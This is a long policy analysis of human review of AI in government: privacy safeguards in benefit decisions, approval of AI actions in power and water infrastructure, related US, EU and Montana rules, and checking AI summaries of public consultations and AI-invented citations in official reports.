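The authority also misused data in ways that no review of a benefit decision would have corrected. In 2018 its systems still held the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021 for keeping this data and for how it had used nationality to assess risk. In 2022 the regulator fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of people suspected of fraud. The list held more than 250,000 people, many of them wrongly suspected, and parents could have stayed on it even after an official restored their family's benefit.

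### What the scandals can teach about AI

MiDAS and Robodebt show how missing facts can lead to wrong decisions. Both agencies treated a total for a long period as evidence about a single week or fortnight, then used it against people who failed to reply. Neither system used machine learning, so they are poor evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. But a language model that reads Dale's April payment as wages makes a similar unsupported inference, and a reviewer with the same incomplete file may well agree with it.

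Fixed rules have one advantage for reviewers, who can find a fault by reading them. Anyone who read the income-spreading formula and knew that people lose jobs in the middle of a quarter could have seen the problem within minutes. One lawyer might have prevented tens of thousands of wrong findings by objecting to one line of the design. A learned model rarely contains a line like that, so the agency has to look for faults in the results by testing the model on cases with known answers and comparing results across groups of people.

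The Dutch case applies more directly to current AI because officials there were reviewing a score whose basis they couldn't see. An agency that wants its reviewers to do better has to tell them what raised the score and what evidence would clear the family.

### Reviewing the use of data

To prevent the harms of processing, people have to review the system's access to data and what it derives from that data.

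| Safeguard | What a person examines | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation before access | Whether the tool needs each kind of data | The tool may infer a fact from data that looked harmless |
| Limits on purpose | Whether a proposed new use fits the reason for collecting the data | Staff may ignore the limit unless the software enforces it |
| Access logs | Which people and programs opened which records | The disclosure has already happened |
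| Audit of inferences | What the system derived about people, and where it stored the result | Another office may already have acted on it |

Suppose the privacy officer at Dale's agency has withheld the notes on her depression from the tool, and a year later the fraud team asks for every summary the tool has written. The officer would then have to decide whether the team should search the summaries of people who applied for a disability benefit for signs of fraud. US law may allow this. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets federal agencies disclose records for a "routine use" that they have announced in a public notice, and GAO's experts warned that agencies could use such exemptions to process data with AI much more widely than intended.

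Logs are most useful when software acts on them immediately. If the tool normally opens about ten records per claim and handles 40 claims an hour, it should open around 400 records an hour. A program could cut off its access at 600 and alert an official, who would find out whether the claims had unusually long files or the tool was copying the database. Without the automatic limit, the official might not discover the problem until a monthly report. The log should record which documents the tool opened but not their contents, or it becomes another store of medical information.

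Auditing what the tool infers requires test files. The agency could invent 200 claimants, including some whose files show a monthly payment to a psychiatric clinic but don't mention any illness. If the tool's summaries describe those claimants as mentally ill, it is inferring health information that the files don't state. The auditor can discover this before the tool reads any real files.

### What the federal guidance leaves out

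American agencies have to design much of this review themselves. GAO's experts identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI, and GAO judged that OMB's guidance could reasonably address 10 of them. As of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed two of those 10 and partially addressed the other eight.

The two were the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of using privacy protections on a large scale. The other eight include gaps in OMB's guidance. OMB requires agencies to test AI but doesn't explain how to do so without exposing the sensitive data in the test. It requires them to track the data they use but gives no advice on keeping sensitive data separate. It also gives no specific advice on including AI in privacy impact assessments, which agencies carry out before introducing systems that handle identifiable information.

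OMB requires agencies to consider privacy in the impact assessment for a high-impact use, but GAO found that OMB's AI guidance doesn't specify the known privacy risks agencies should consider. Without such a list, a privacy officer might check who receives the output but not think to test what the tool can infer.

GAO's score measures whether the guidance covers a subject, so it is weak evidence of how well agencies protect data in practice. The standard for "fully addressed" was also fairly low. On staff skills, for instance, GAO gave credit for a statement that agencies are strongly encouraged to recruit and keep technical talent. An agency may also have good safeguards that OMB never asked for. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known risks and provide more guidance or information on the eight partly covered subjects. OMB did not comment on the draft.

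### Checking a tool that removes personal details

AI can also reduce the exposure of personal information, which is the aim of the Labor Department's high-impact redaction tool. According to the department's *SI Use Case Inventory*, the tool works on text fields and greatly reduces manual effort and staffing costs while protecting privacy. The department does not name the records involved. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, had planned to use software to automatically remove sensitive information from injury data, some of which it would publish online, according to Haynes Boone's *OSHA Announces Expansion of Submission Requirements for Injury and Illness Data*. It is unclear whether this is the same tool.

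Suppose a redaction tool processes 100,000 short accounts of workplace injuries and leaves a name in 300 of them. An official who reads 500 accounts at random can expect to find one or two of those 300, and has a 22% chance of finding none. She would have to read about 1,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. Even then, she would find only a few of them, so the agency would have to hold back the whole batch while someone fixed the tool and ran it again.

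She could read all 100,000 before publication, but at a minute each this would take 1,667 hours. A faster method is to run a second, differently designed tool and have her read only the accounts in which it marks something the original tool left in. If the second tool finds 90% of the missed names and wrongly marks 2% of the clean accounts, she would read about 2,260 accounts in 38 hours. Around 30 names would still be published, or more if both tools tended to miss the same unusual names.

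A text can also identify someone without giving a name or number. Colleagues of "the only female welder at the plant" will know who she is. A reviewer has to ask who could recognise the person, and may need to know something about the workplace to answer.

### A wrong summary and a thousand chatbot users

A recent example of a person catching a wrong AI summary comes from British social care. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who worked on or with AI in the UK public sector. One described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it "called out something completely different". If she hadn't read it, the interviewee said, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

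This is a second-hand account of one incident, so it can't show how often social workers catch such errors. She may have caught this one because she had written the assessment or read it recently, which gave her something to compare the summary with, as the Allegheny hotline workers had for their scores.

The same study also describes a privacy risk that such a check can't remove. Participants said that council staff were secretly putting sensitive case notes into public chatbots, despite national guidance against it. One spoke of well over a thousand users a month in a council's traffic to ChatGPT, although it's unclear how many of them entered personal data. A social worker who pastes a child's case notes into a public chatbot can protect the care plan by carefully correcting the summary, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of the notes to an outside company.

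Banning public chatbots may not be enough. Participants described policies that staff couldn't find or understand, and some said that slow approval of official tools was pushing people towards risky workarounds. A council could block public chatbots on its own devices, but a social worker with a report due in the morning may use one on her phone. She is more likely to follow the rules if the council gives her an approved tool that does the same job.

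The label on an approved tool doesn't show where the data go. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that Consult, the British government AI unit's own tool for sorting responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before authorising a tool, a council should find out which companies process the text, how long they keep it and whether they may train models on it.

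### Does human review expose more data?

One argument against human review is that it exposes personal information to more people, since every caseworker who opens Dale's file learns about her health. On this view, a government that cares about privacy should leave more of the work to machines.

For some tasks, a program can protect privacy better than a human can. To check whether a claimant's income is below a limit, a program can query the tax record and return only "yes" or "no". A clerk who does the same check with bank statements also sees where the claimant shops, which doctor she pays and whom she sends money to. The program is more private if it reads only the data it needs, runs on systems the agency controls, keeps no copy and returns an answer that reveals little else. A chatbot that summarises a whole medical file for storage on a supplier's server meets none of these conditions.

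Exposure also depends on how many files a thief can reach in one break-in, as well as on how many people see each file. Suppose 40 caseworkers can each open a different 250 of an agency's 10,000 files. A thief who steals one caseworker's password gets 250 files. If the agency replaces the caseworkers with one program that can open all 10,000, fewer people normally read the files, but a thief who takes control of the program gets all of them.

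An agency can also make human review less intrusive. The official who checks Dale's refusal needs the bank entry, the payslip and the letter from Dale's employer, but not the scans of her spine. The agency could show the official only the documents relevant to the disputed point and allow access to others once the official records a reason. That access must be quick, since the decisive document may be one that nobody thought relevant. Staff can run routine tests of the tool on invented claimants and keep real files for a smaller check inside a secure system.

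Technical protections can help but have limits. GAO's experts mention differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to data or results so that nobody can confidently work out one person's details. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the results less accurate. Encryption protects stored files from thieves, but it doesn't stop an authorised system from decrypting them and inferring that someone has an illness.

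Review exposes personal records to another reader, which is easiest to justify when the person stands to lose something. Suppose the agency's tool recommends paying 7,000 of 10,000 claims and refusing 3,000. If staff review every refusal and a random 200 of the approvals, they don't open the medical records of the other 6,800 claimants. The agency still needs to check the 200 to find wrongful payments, because appeals don't reveal them. If the agency first wrote to Dale about her April payment and she replied with the payslip, the official might not need to open her medical records.

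## When should a person approve what AI does in critical infrastructure?

A person should approve an AI system's action in critical infrastructure if she has time to understand it before harm occurs, and if waiting for her does less damage than the mistakes she would catch. A benefits agency can give a claimant two weeks to send in a payslip, but a power company has roughly a tenth of a second to disconnect a short-circuited line before the fault damages equipment or destabilises the surrounding grid. When there isn't time for a person to understand the action, engineers have to limit in advance what the system may do, and someone has to check afterwards what it did.

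### Milliseconds, minutes and days

Consider a regional power grid and a water-treatment plant, both invented, that use AI at three speeds.

| Time available | Power grid | Water treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Disconnecting a short-circuited line: engineers set limits in advance | Closing a valve when chlorine gas leaks: engineers set limits in advance |
| Minutes | Relieving an overloaded line: an operator can approve, if few alarms come at once | Adjusting the chlorine dose: an operator supervises small changes and approves large ones |
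| Days | Choosing which transformer to repair next week: an engineer approves | Choosing which filter to take out of service: a manager approves |

The fastest actions finish before anyone in the control room sees an alarm. On the grid, a protective relay detects a surge of current and signals a breaker to open. Engineers decide months earlier what current counts as a fault, how long the relay waits and which breaker opens if the first one sticks. If a grid company replaces those settings with a trained model, it can test the model on recordings of past faults and keep a conventional relay as a backup. It has to test for missed faults, which can let a line burn, and for needless trips, which can cut off power to a hospital.

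When a decision can wait a few minutes, whether the operator has time to approve it depends on how busy she is. Suppose a storm brings down a power line and its load shifts to another, which can carry the extra power for 15 minutes before it overheats. The AI recommends reducing a power station's output. The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to check the readings, one to decide and two to act, which leaves seven to spare. If the storm overloads two lines at once and she handles them in turn, she finishes the second after 16 minutes, one minute too late.

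A company that tests its approval process on a calm day will get a misleading result. It should test with as many simultaneous alarms as it expects on its worst day, and decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. For example, it might let the software reduce a power station's output after ten minutes without a reply, but never cut off customers.

Operators have more time to review changes to water treatment, because treated water usually spends a while in tanks before anyone drinks it. But a controller that adjusts the chlorine dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, and approving them all at three minutes each would take over 14 hours. The plant could let the controller adjust the dose freely within a narrow range and require approval outside it. If 2% of adjustments fall outside the range, the operator has about six a day to approve, which takes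 under 20 minutes. The plant has to limit the total change over a day as well as each step, or a series of small mistakes could add up to a dangerous dose.

Ordinary approval works well when a decision can take days. An engineer can inspect a transformer before she agrees to take it out of service. But as with leak detection, she may miss a failing transformer that the software didn't flag.

### Should the system wait for approval?

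Even when an operator has time to approve an action, waiting for her can do harm. Suppose the water plant's AI can close the outlet to the town when its sensors indicate contamination. Of every 100 alarms, 90 are false, and a needless shutdown costs $50,000. An operator takes ten minutes to check an alarm. She correctly dismisses 80% of false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones. Ten minutes of contaminated water does $200,000 of harm, and dismissing a real alarm does $5 million of harm.

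| Arrangement, per 100 alarms | Needless shutdowns | Harm while waiting | Real alarms dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI closes the outlet and nobody reviews it | $4.5m | None | None | $4.5m |
| The AI waits for approval | $0.9m | $1.9m | $2.5m | $5.3m |
| The AI closes the outlet, and the operator decides whether to reopen it | $1.0m | None | $2.5m | $3.5m |

On these figures, requiring approval first is worse than having no review. The cheapest arrangement lets the AI close the outlet at once and the operator decide whether to reopen it. It works because a storage tank can supply the town for ten minutes, so a brief closure costs only $2,000. If a second operator also had to agree before the outlet reopened, and her mistakes were independent of the first operator's, the total cost would fall to about $1.9 million. In practice both operators would probably look at the same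 sensors, so the saving would be smaller.

The plant can therefore let software move it towards safety on its own and require a person to move it back. This works only if there is a safe state to move to. If the outlet stays closed for six hours, the town's fire hydrants may run dry. Shutting off part of a power grid isn't harmless either, because the power from a disconnected line shifts to neighbouring lines and can overload them too.

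### The footnote on safety mechanisms

US federal policy allows for some AI that has to act before anyone approves it. In a footnote to the fail-safe requirement in M-25-21, its memorandum on federal AI use, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. OMB accepts that requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still determine "the appropriate oversight and accountability processes" for it.

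OMB doesn't describe those processes. For a valve that closes when chlorine leaks, the agency could have a named engineer sign off on the settings and have staff investigate every activation the next day. Someone should also trigger the valve periodically as a test, because if it never activates, the agency has no record of whether it still works.

The footnote's exception is narrow. Software that reschedules power stations every few seconds to save fuel isn't a safety mechanism, so its speed alone wouldn't qualify it. OMB's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so the memorandum never covered conventional relays. The memorandum binds federal agencies, such as those that run federal dams, but not the private companies and local governments that run most American power and water systems.

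### The cyber agencies' guidance of December 2025

Those companies and local governments can turn to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote this guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The guidance is for infrastructure owners and operators generally, and following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

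1. Understand AI, including how it can fail and what staff need to learn about it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and tests away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It distinguishes passive AI, which only makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences how equipment is controlled. A recommendation can go through the approval process a plant already uses for engineering changes. With active AI, CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to set when a person steps in.

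CISA says to "limit" active control without a person but gives no test for when it is acceptable. It is much firmer about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. These models can invent plausible readings, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different answers. CISA finds that language models typically run on business networks, while predictive models run closer to the equipment.

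CISA wants mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to become before this happens, and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures. They should also negotiate with suppliers for the ability to switch AI features off, and ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection.

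Conventional automation is the only realistic fallback for the fastest tasks, since nobody can clear a short circuit by hand in a tenth of a second. Manual control suits slower tasks, such as setting a chlorine dose.

CISA also tells operators to compare how often an AI system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. If software checks 1,000 motors a day, one of which is failing, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive about ten false alarms for each real one. After a month, they may stop looking carefully. CISA lists the extra mental load from false alarms as a hazard in itself.

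In one of CISA's examples, a fictional assessment, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves plenty of time for an engineer to approve each repair. CISA lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the AI misses a failure, which could do more damage.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A plant can return to manual control only if somebody can still run it manually. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who operate industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is difficult to keep people able to do this.

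Designers automate a process partly because they think people are slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator still has to handle the rest, including emergencies nobody foresaw. She also gets less practice, so her skills fade. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than the job used to demand.

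The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of a sudden alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

Having a person watch the automation does little to solve this. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Like Green, she doubted that people could check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, and she called the task impossible.

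The problem may stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant often used to run it by hand and can draw on experience that their successors will lack.

CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. It also argues that keeping people in the loop maintains their training, but this is only partly convincing. An operator who approves dose changes all year practises judging recommendations, which is different from working out a dose herself when two sensors disagree.

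In *Load-Bearing*, a paper on infrastructure resilience, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They also note that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable a grid operator's AI when she most needs help, so the manual fallback must not rely on the same connections.

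### Drills and manual running

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Suppose the water plant has ten operators and its AI hands back control twice a year, so each operator can expect to take over once every five years. If each operator also ran the plant by hand for four hours a month, the plant would be under manual control for 480 hours a year, or 5.5% of the time. If the AI saves $200,000 a year in chemicals and energy, the plant would lose about $11,000 of that saving. An operator may make a mistake while practising, but she can practise on a calm afternoon with a colleague beside her.

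Running a plant manually preserves operators' ordinary skills, but it doesn't teach them to handle a burst main or a false sensor reading, because few plants would create one on purpose. Simulators can teach this, although Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies as well as specific responses. For example, CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

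A useful drill would make the AI fail in a way that is hard to notice. The trainer could feed it a chlorine reading that drifts slightly each hour, then record when the operator notices, how long she takes to describe the plant's true condition and whether she restores a safe dose in time. If she takes 25 minutes and only 15 are available, then even if the plant's policy calls for human control, the plant needs a tighter automatic limit or a larger tank.

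Designers can help by making failures easy to see. CISA wants AI to "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations. Bainbridge thought automation should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A water system can do both by sounding an alarm while it keeps the water flowing, but if it kept the water flowing without an alarm, it would make its operators' job harder.

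Bainbridge's last irony concerns cost. The most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Three incidents that tested human control

Three well-known incidents tested parts of this advice, though none of them involved AI.

In August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and for more than an hour the operators didn't realise they were no longer receiving alarms. Power lines failed one after another, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint investigation found that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented it. The operators had enough time to intervene but didn't know they needed to.

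In December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. This is good evidence for keeping a manual fallback and enough people who know how to use it.

In February 2021, an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100 and immediately changed it back. Local officials blamed an intruder, and said that the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes and that other checks would have caught the change. The FBI later said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The operator caught the change, but a fixed upper limit on the setting would have blocked it even if he had been looking away.

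### Europe's safety components

So far, few binding rules deal specifically with AI in infrastructure. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's human oversight rules, in Article 14, will apply to these systems from December 2027.

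The explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines a safety component as one that directly protects infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the system to function. Systems that monitor water pressure may qualify, but components used only for cybersecurity do not. The European Commission also gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

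Under this definition, AI that monitors water pressure for danger would be high-risk. But a supplier could argue that AI that runs the pumps isn't a safety component because the plant cannot function without it, even though this AI may be able to do more damage. A regulator might answer that the pump controller also protects people, and its classification would depend on its intended purpose.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The oversight rules may therefore not cover every AI system that can open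 a valve.

### Montana's missing off switch

Montana's law is already in force but requires very little. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have needed a plan for operating without the AI, and would have had to review and test that plan every year.

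Legislators removed both requirements. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) only requires the organisation to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", and sets no deadline. The policy must consider a recognised framework for managing AI risks, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A water company could therefore comply without ever having practised switching off its AI.

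The duty may not apply to that company. Montana's law covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", but the legislature did not define that term. It also excluded AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", and a supplier could claim that adjusting a chlorine dose is one. Montana's separate rule on human review is far stricter and applies even to parking fines.

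A fair argument against a mandatory shutdown is that abruptly disconnecting a controller could itself cut off the water. The first version dealt with this by having operators consider such disruption. It is harder to see what the public gained from dropping the annual test of the fallback plan.

Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately. Legislators had removed the requirement for a shutdown mechanism, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports, but Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* wrongly lists it among the act's requirements. An Ohio House committee has advanced a similar bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which would also require risk management policies for infrastructure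 that AI controls.

### The American standards profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government and industry, has started work on more specific guidance. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced an infrastructure "profile" that will adapt NIST's general AI risk framework for power companies, water utilities and similar operators. The profile will cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and ways for a system to lose performance gradually.

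Sheh and Stanley list eight examples of AI that operators might use. They mention a human in the loop only for monitoring compliance and risk, which is among the slowest of the eight tasks. For robots and vehicles, they describe redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers. For software that optimises a process, they describe alerting human supervisors when conditions deteriorate. These examples are consistent with requiring human approval only for actions that leave time for it, although Sheh and Stanley don't state this as a rule.

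NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile as of early October 2026. Its *Concept Note* invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will give feedback. NIST is also planning separate guidance on AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop for that project warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond.

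The profile will be voluntary, but Mondaq (2026) predicts it will become the standard in practice for American energy companies. Federal pipeline security rules already let operators use NIST's cybersecurity framework to show they comply, and insurers include expectations based on NIST's work in their contracts. The precedent is reasonable, but it comes from cybersecurity, where operators have had years to learn the framework.

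Montana's law offers another possible route because it requires operators to consider the latest version of a recognised framework, and it lists NIST's first. NIST is revising the current version, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. If the new version recommends a tested manual fallback, a Montana operator that chooses to follow NIST will have to consider the safeguard that the state's legislators removed, though not necessarily adopt it.

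## What counts as human review of a policy decision made with AI?

Staff at a water plant can test their fallback plan every year because they know what safe water is. Officials who make policy often have no such standard. A reviewer can use Ruth Dale's payslip to prove that a caseworker wrongly counted her holiday pay as wages, but no document can show how generous a disability benefit should be, or how much hardship a government should accept to keep its rules simple.

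Suppose Dale's agency proposes a rule that counts any payment from an employer as wages for the month it arrives. The rule would repeat the tool's mistake in every similar claim, and caseworkers would have to apply it. Reviewing individual claims would no longer help, so someone would have to catch the mistake while the rule is still a draft.

A useful test of whether an official has reviewed a policy decision is whether she has examined enough of the evidence to defend it with her own reasons. If she can only repeat the AI's reasons, she has adopted its decision. American law comes fairly close to requiring such a review, though courts have trouble enforcing the requirement.

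### The duty to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain the basis of the final version. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department, which had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to require airbags alone. Under that ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data, connect the facts to its choice and consider every important aspect of the problem.

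An agency must also respond to significant comments, and a comment can be significant even if only one person makes it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern that commenters had raised.

Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later. The reasons also have to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the explanation contrived. An official who chose a policy for one reason and had a chatbot write a more respectable justification would risk the same result.

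The law on delegation is less clear. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that agencies may generally delegate decisions to their own staff, but need Congress's permission to delegate them to outside bodies. Agencies may still take outside advice. These cases concern people and organisations, and it is unsettled how courts would apply them to software. An agency that used an AI summary as advice would probably have a strong case, but it would have a much weaker one if it issued whatever the model produced.

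It would be difficult to prove that an official had not properly reviewed a decision, because courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached one. A court could therefore accept a well-written explanation even if the official who signed it had barely read it.

### Summarising public comments

Of the main uses of AI in policy work, summarising comments seems to have the least influence on the result. The UK government does this with Consult, which proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that the tool makes no policy decisions.

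The largest test used a 2025 consultation on disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses. In the main phase, reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses. In a separate phase, where two people checked each response, the pair agreed completely on 65%. The Incubator for AI, which built Consult, concluded that Consult's results matched the reviewers' results more closely than the reviewers' results matched each other.

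This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer first. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response. One reviewer adds C and another removes B. Each has made one change to Consult's list, but their lists now differ by two themes. Because the reviewers all started from Consult's list, their lists will tend to be closer to it than to each other.

Reviewers may agree more with an AI tool when they start from its output. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's tool found 75% of the themes that people had identified independently, and 90% when reviewers began with the tool's list and corrected it. The different starting point may explain only part of this gap, because the two tests only partly overlapped. Most of the questions in the first test came from surveys of paid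 online workers, and the developers improved the tool for some of the later consultations.

Reviewers of Consult's work caught many omissions. They added 19,047 themes to responses, removed 6,498, and marked 4.5% of responses as containing a point that wasn't on the list of themes. They could do this because they had the original responses in front of them. Their median time was 19 seconds, which may be enough to review a 30-word response.

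In May 2025 the UK government said it would soon use its AI tool Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though officials would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted the responses. For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. At 19 seconds per response, 22 hours would be enough to check about 4,200 responses.

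The same announcement reports that Consult matched at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. A fairer measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong themes. On that measure, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. That is still a good result, and it suggests that sorting by hand was never very consistent.

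About 96% of the 50,114 responses to the water review came through four campaigns, according to the Independent Water Commission (2025). The review's best safeguard, which had little to do with Consult, was that the Commission's policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. These submissions were probably more likely to contain an unusual technical point.

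### The point that 250 people raised

Suppose 50,000 people comment on the proposed wages rule, and 250 of them point out that employers often pay for unused holiday weeks after someone stops work. The AI summary lists 15 themes, but not this one. Everything in the summary is accurate, as with the summary of Dale's file that left out her employer's letter, so an official who reads only the summary won't find the omission.

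Consult's evaluation would not have detected this omission either. The Incubator tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, but it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, and the holiday point appears in 0.5%. Leaving out rare themes makes sense for describing what most people think, but an agency also has to answer an unusual objection that exposes a flaw in its rule.

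To find the point, the official has to read some of the comments. A random sample of 600 would contain about three of the 250 and would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The Department for Transport found that reviewers needed one to five hours per 100 responses, so the sample would take six to 30 hours, compared with 500 to 2,500 hours for all 50,000. The department's calculator recommends smaller samples, such as 120 out of 5,000, but these are meant for finding themes that appear in at least 5% of responses. A sample of 120 would miss the holiday point 55% of the time.

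The official also has to recognise the point when she reads it. If she overlooks it half the times it appears, perhaps because the commenter buried it in a long story about a former boss, the chance that she misses it entirely in a sample of 600 rises from 5% to 22%.

She can sample fewer comments if she first sets aside the form letters. If 48,000 comments are copies of a few campaign letters and all 250 holiday comments are among the other 2,000, a random sample of 23 from that group would have about the same 5% chance of including none of them. But if only one person, a payroll expert, had raised the holiday issue, even a sample of 600 from the full 50,000 would miss it almost 99% of the time. The agency should therefore have someone read every substantial submission from people with relevant expertise, as the water commission did.

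The transport ministry's tool also lists "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy, and people review that list. This is sensible, but the list can also miss such points.

### Gathering evidence

When officials ask AI to find evidence, they may get sources that don't exist. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on an automated system that penalises jobseekers. The report cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

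Neither the firm's review nor the department's caught the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

In May 2025 the news outlet NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and corrected the report. Some of the report's links contained markers typical of ChatGPT, but the government did not confirm using AI.

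### Can anyone check the work without redoing it?

Some researchers think that most errors by general-purpose AI are much harder to find than a made-up book. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review works best with narrow tools. A facial recognition system produces a match with a known error rate, and an officer adds what she knows about the suspect. But when a language model writes an intelligence assessment, it does the officer's own analysis. Relins and Birks argue that she can find an error in it only if she already knows the correct analysis, which would make the AI redundant, or if she repeats the work herself.

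This claim is right about omissions and judgement but too broad when applied to facts and sums. The following figures are invented and describe a policy paper that would take an official 70 hours to write without AI.

| Part of the paper | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading 60 sources | 40 hours | 3 hours to confirm that they exist, and 15 to confirm that they support the claims |
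| Calculating the costs | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Including all the important evidence | Part of the 40 hours above | About 40 hours, for a fresh search |
| Weighing the options | 20 hours | About 20 hours |

Checking the sources and sums takes 19 hours and would have exposed the invented references in the Australian report. Checking everything takes 79 hours, nine more than writing the paper without AI. On these figures, Relins and Birks are correct that an agency can't check everything and still get the full time saving.

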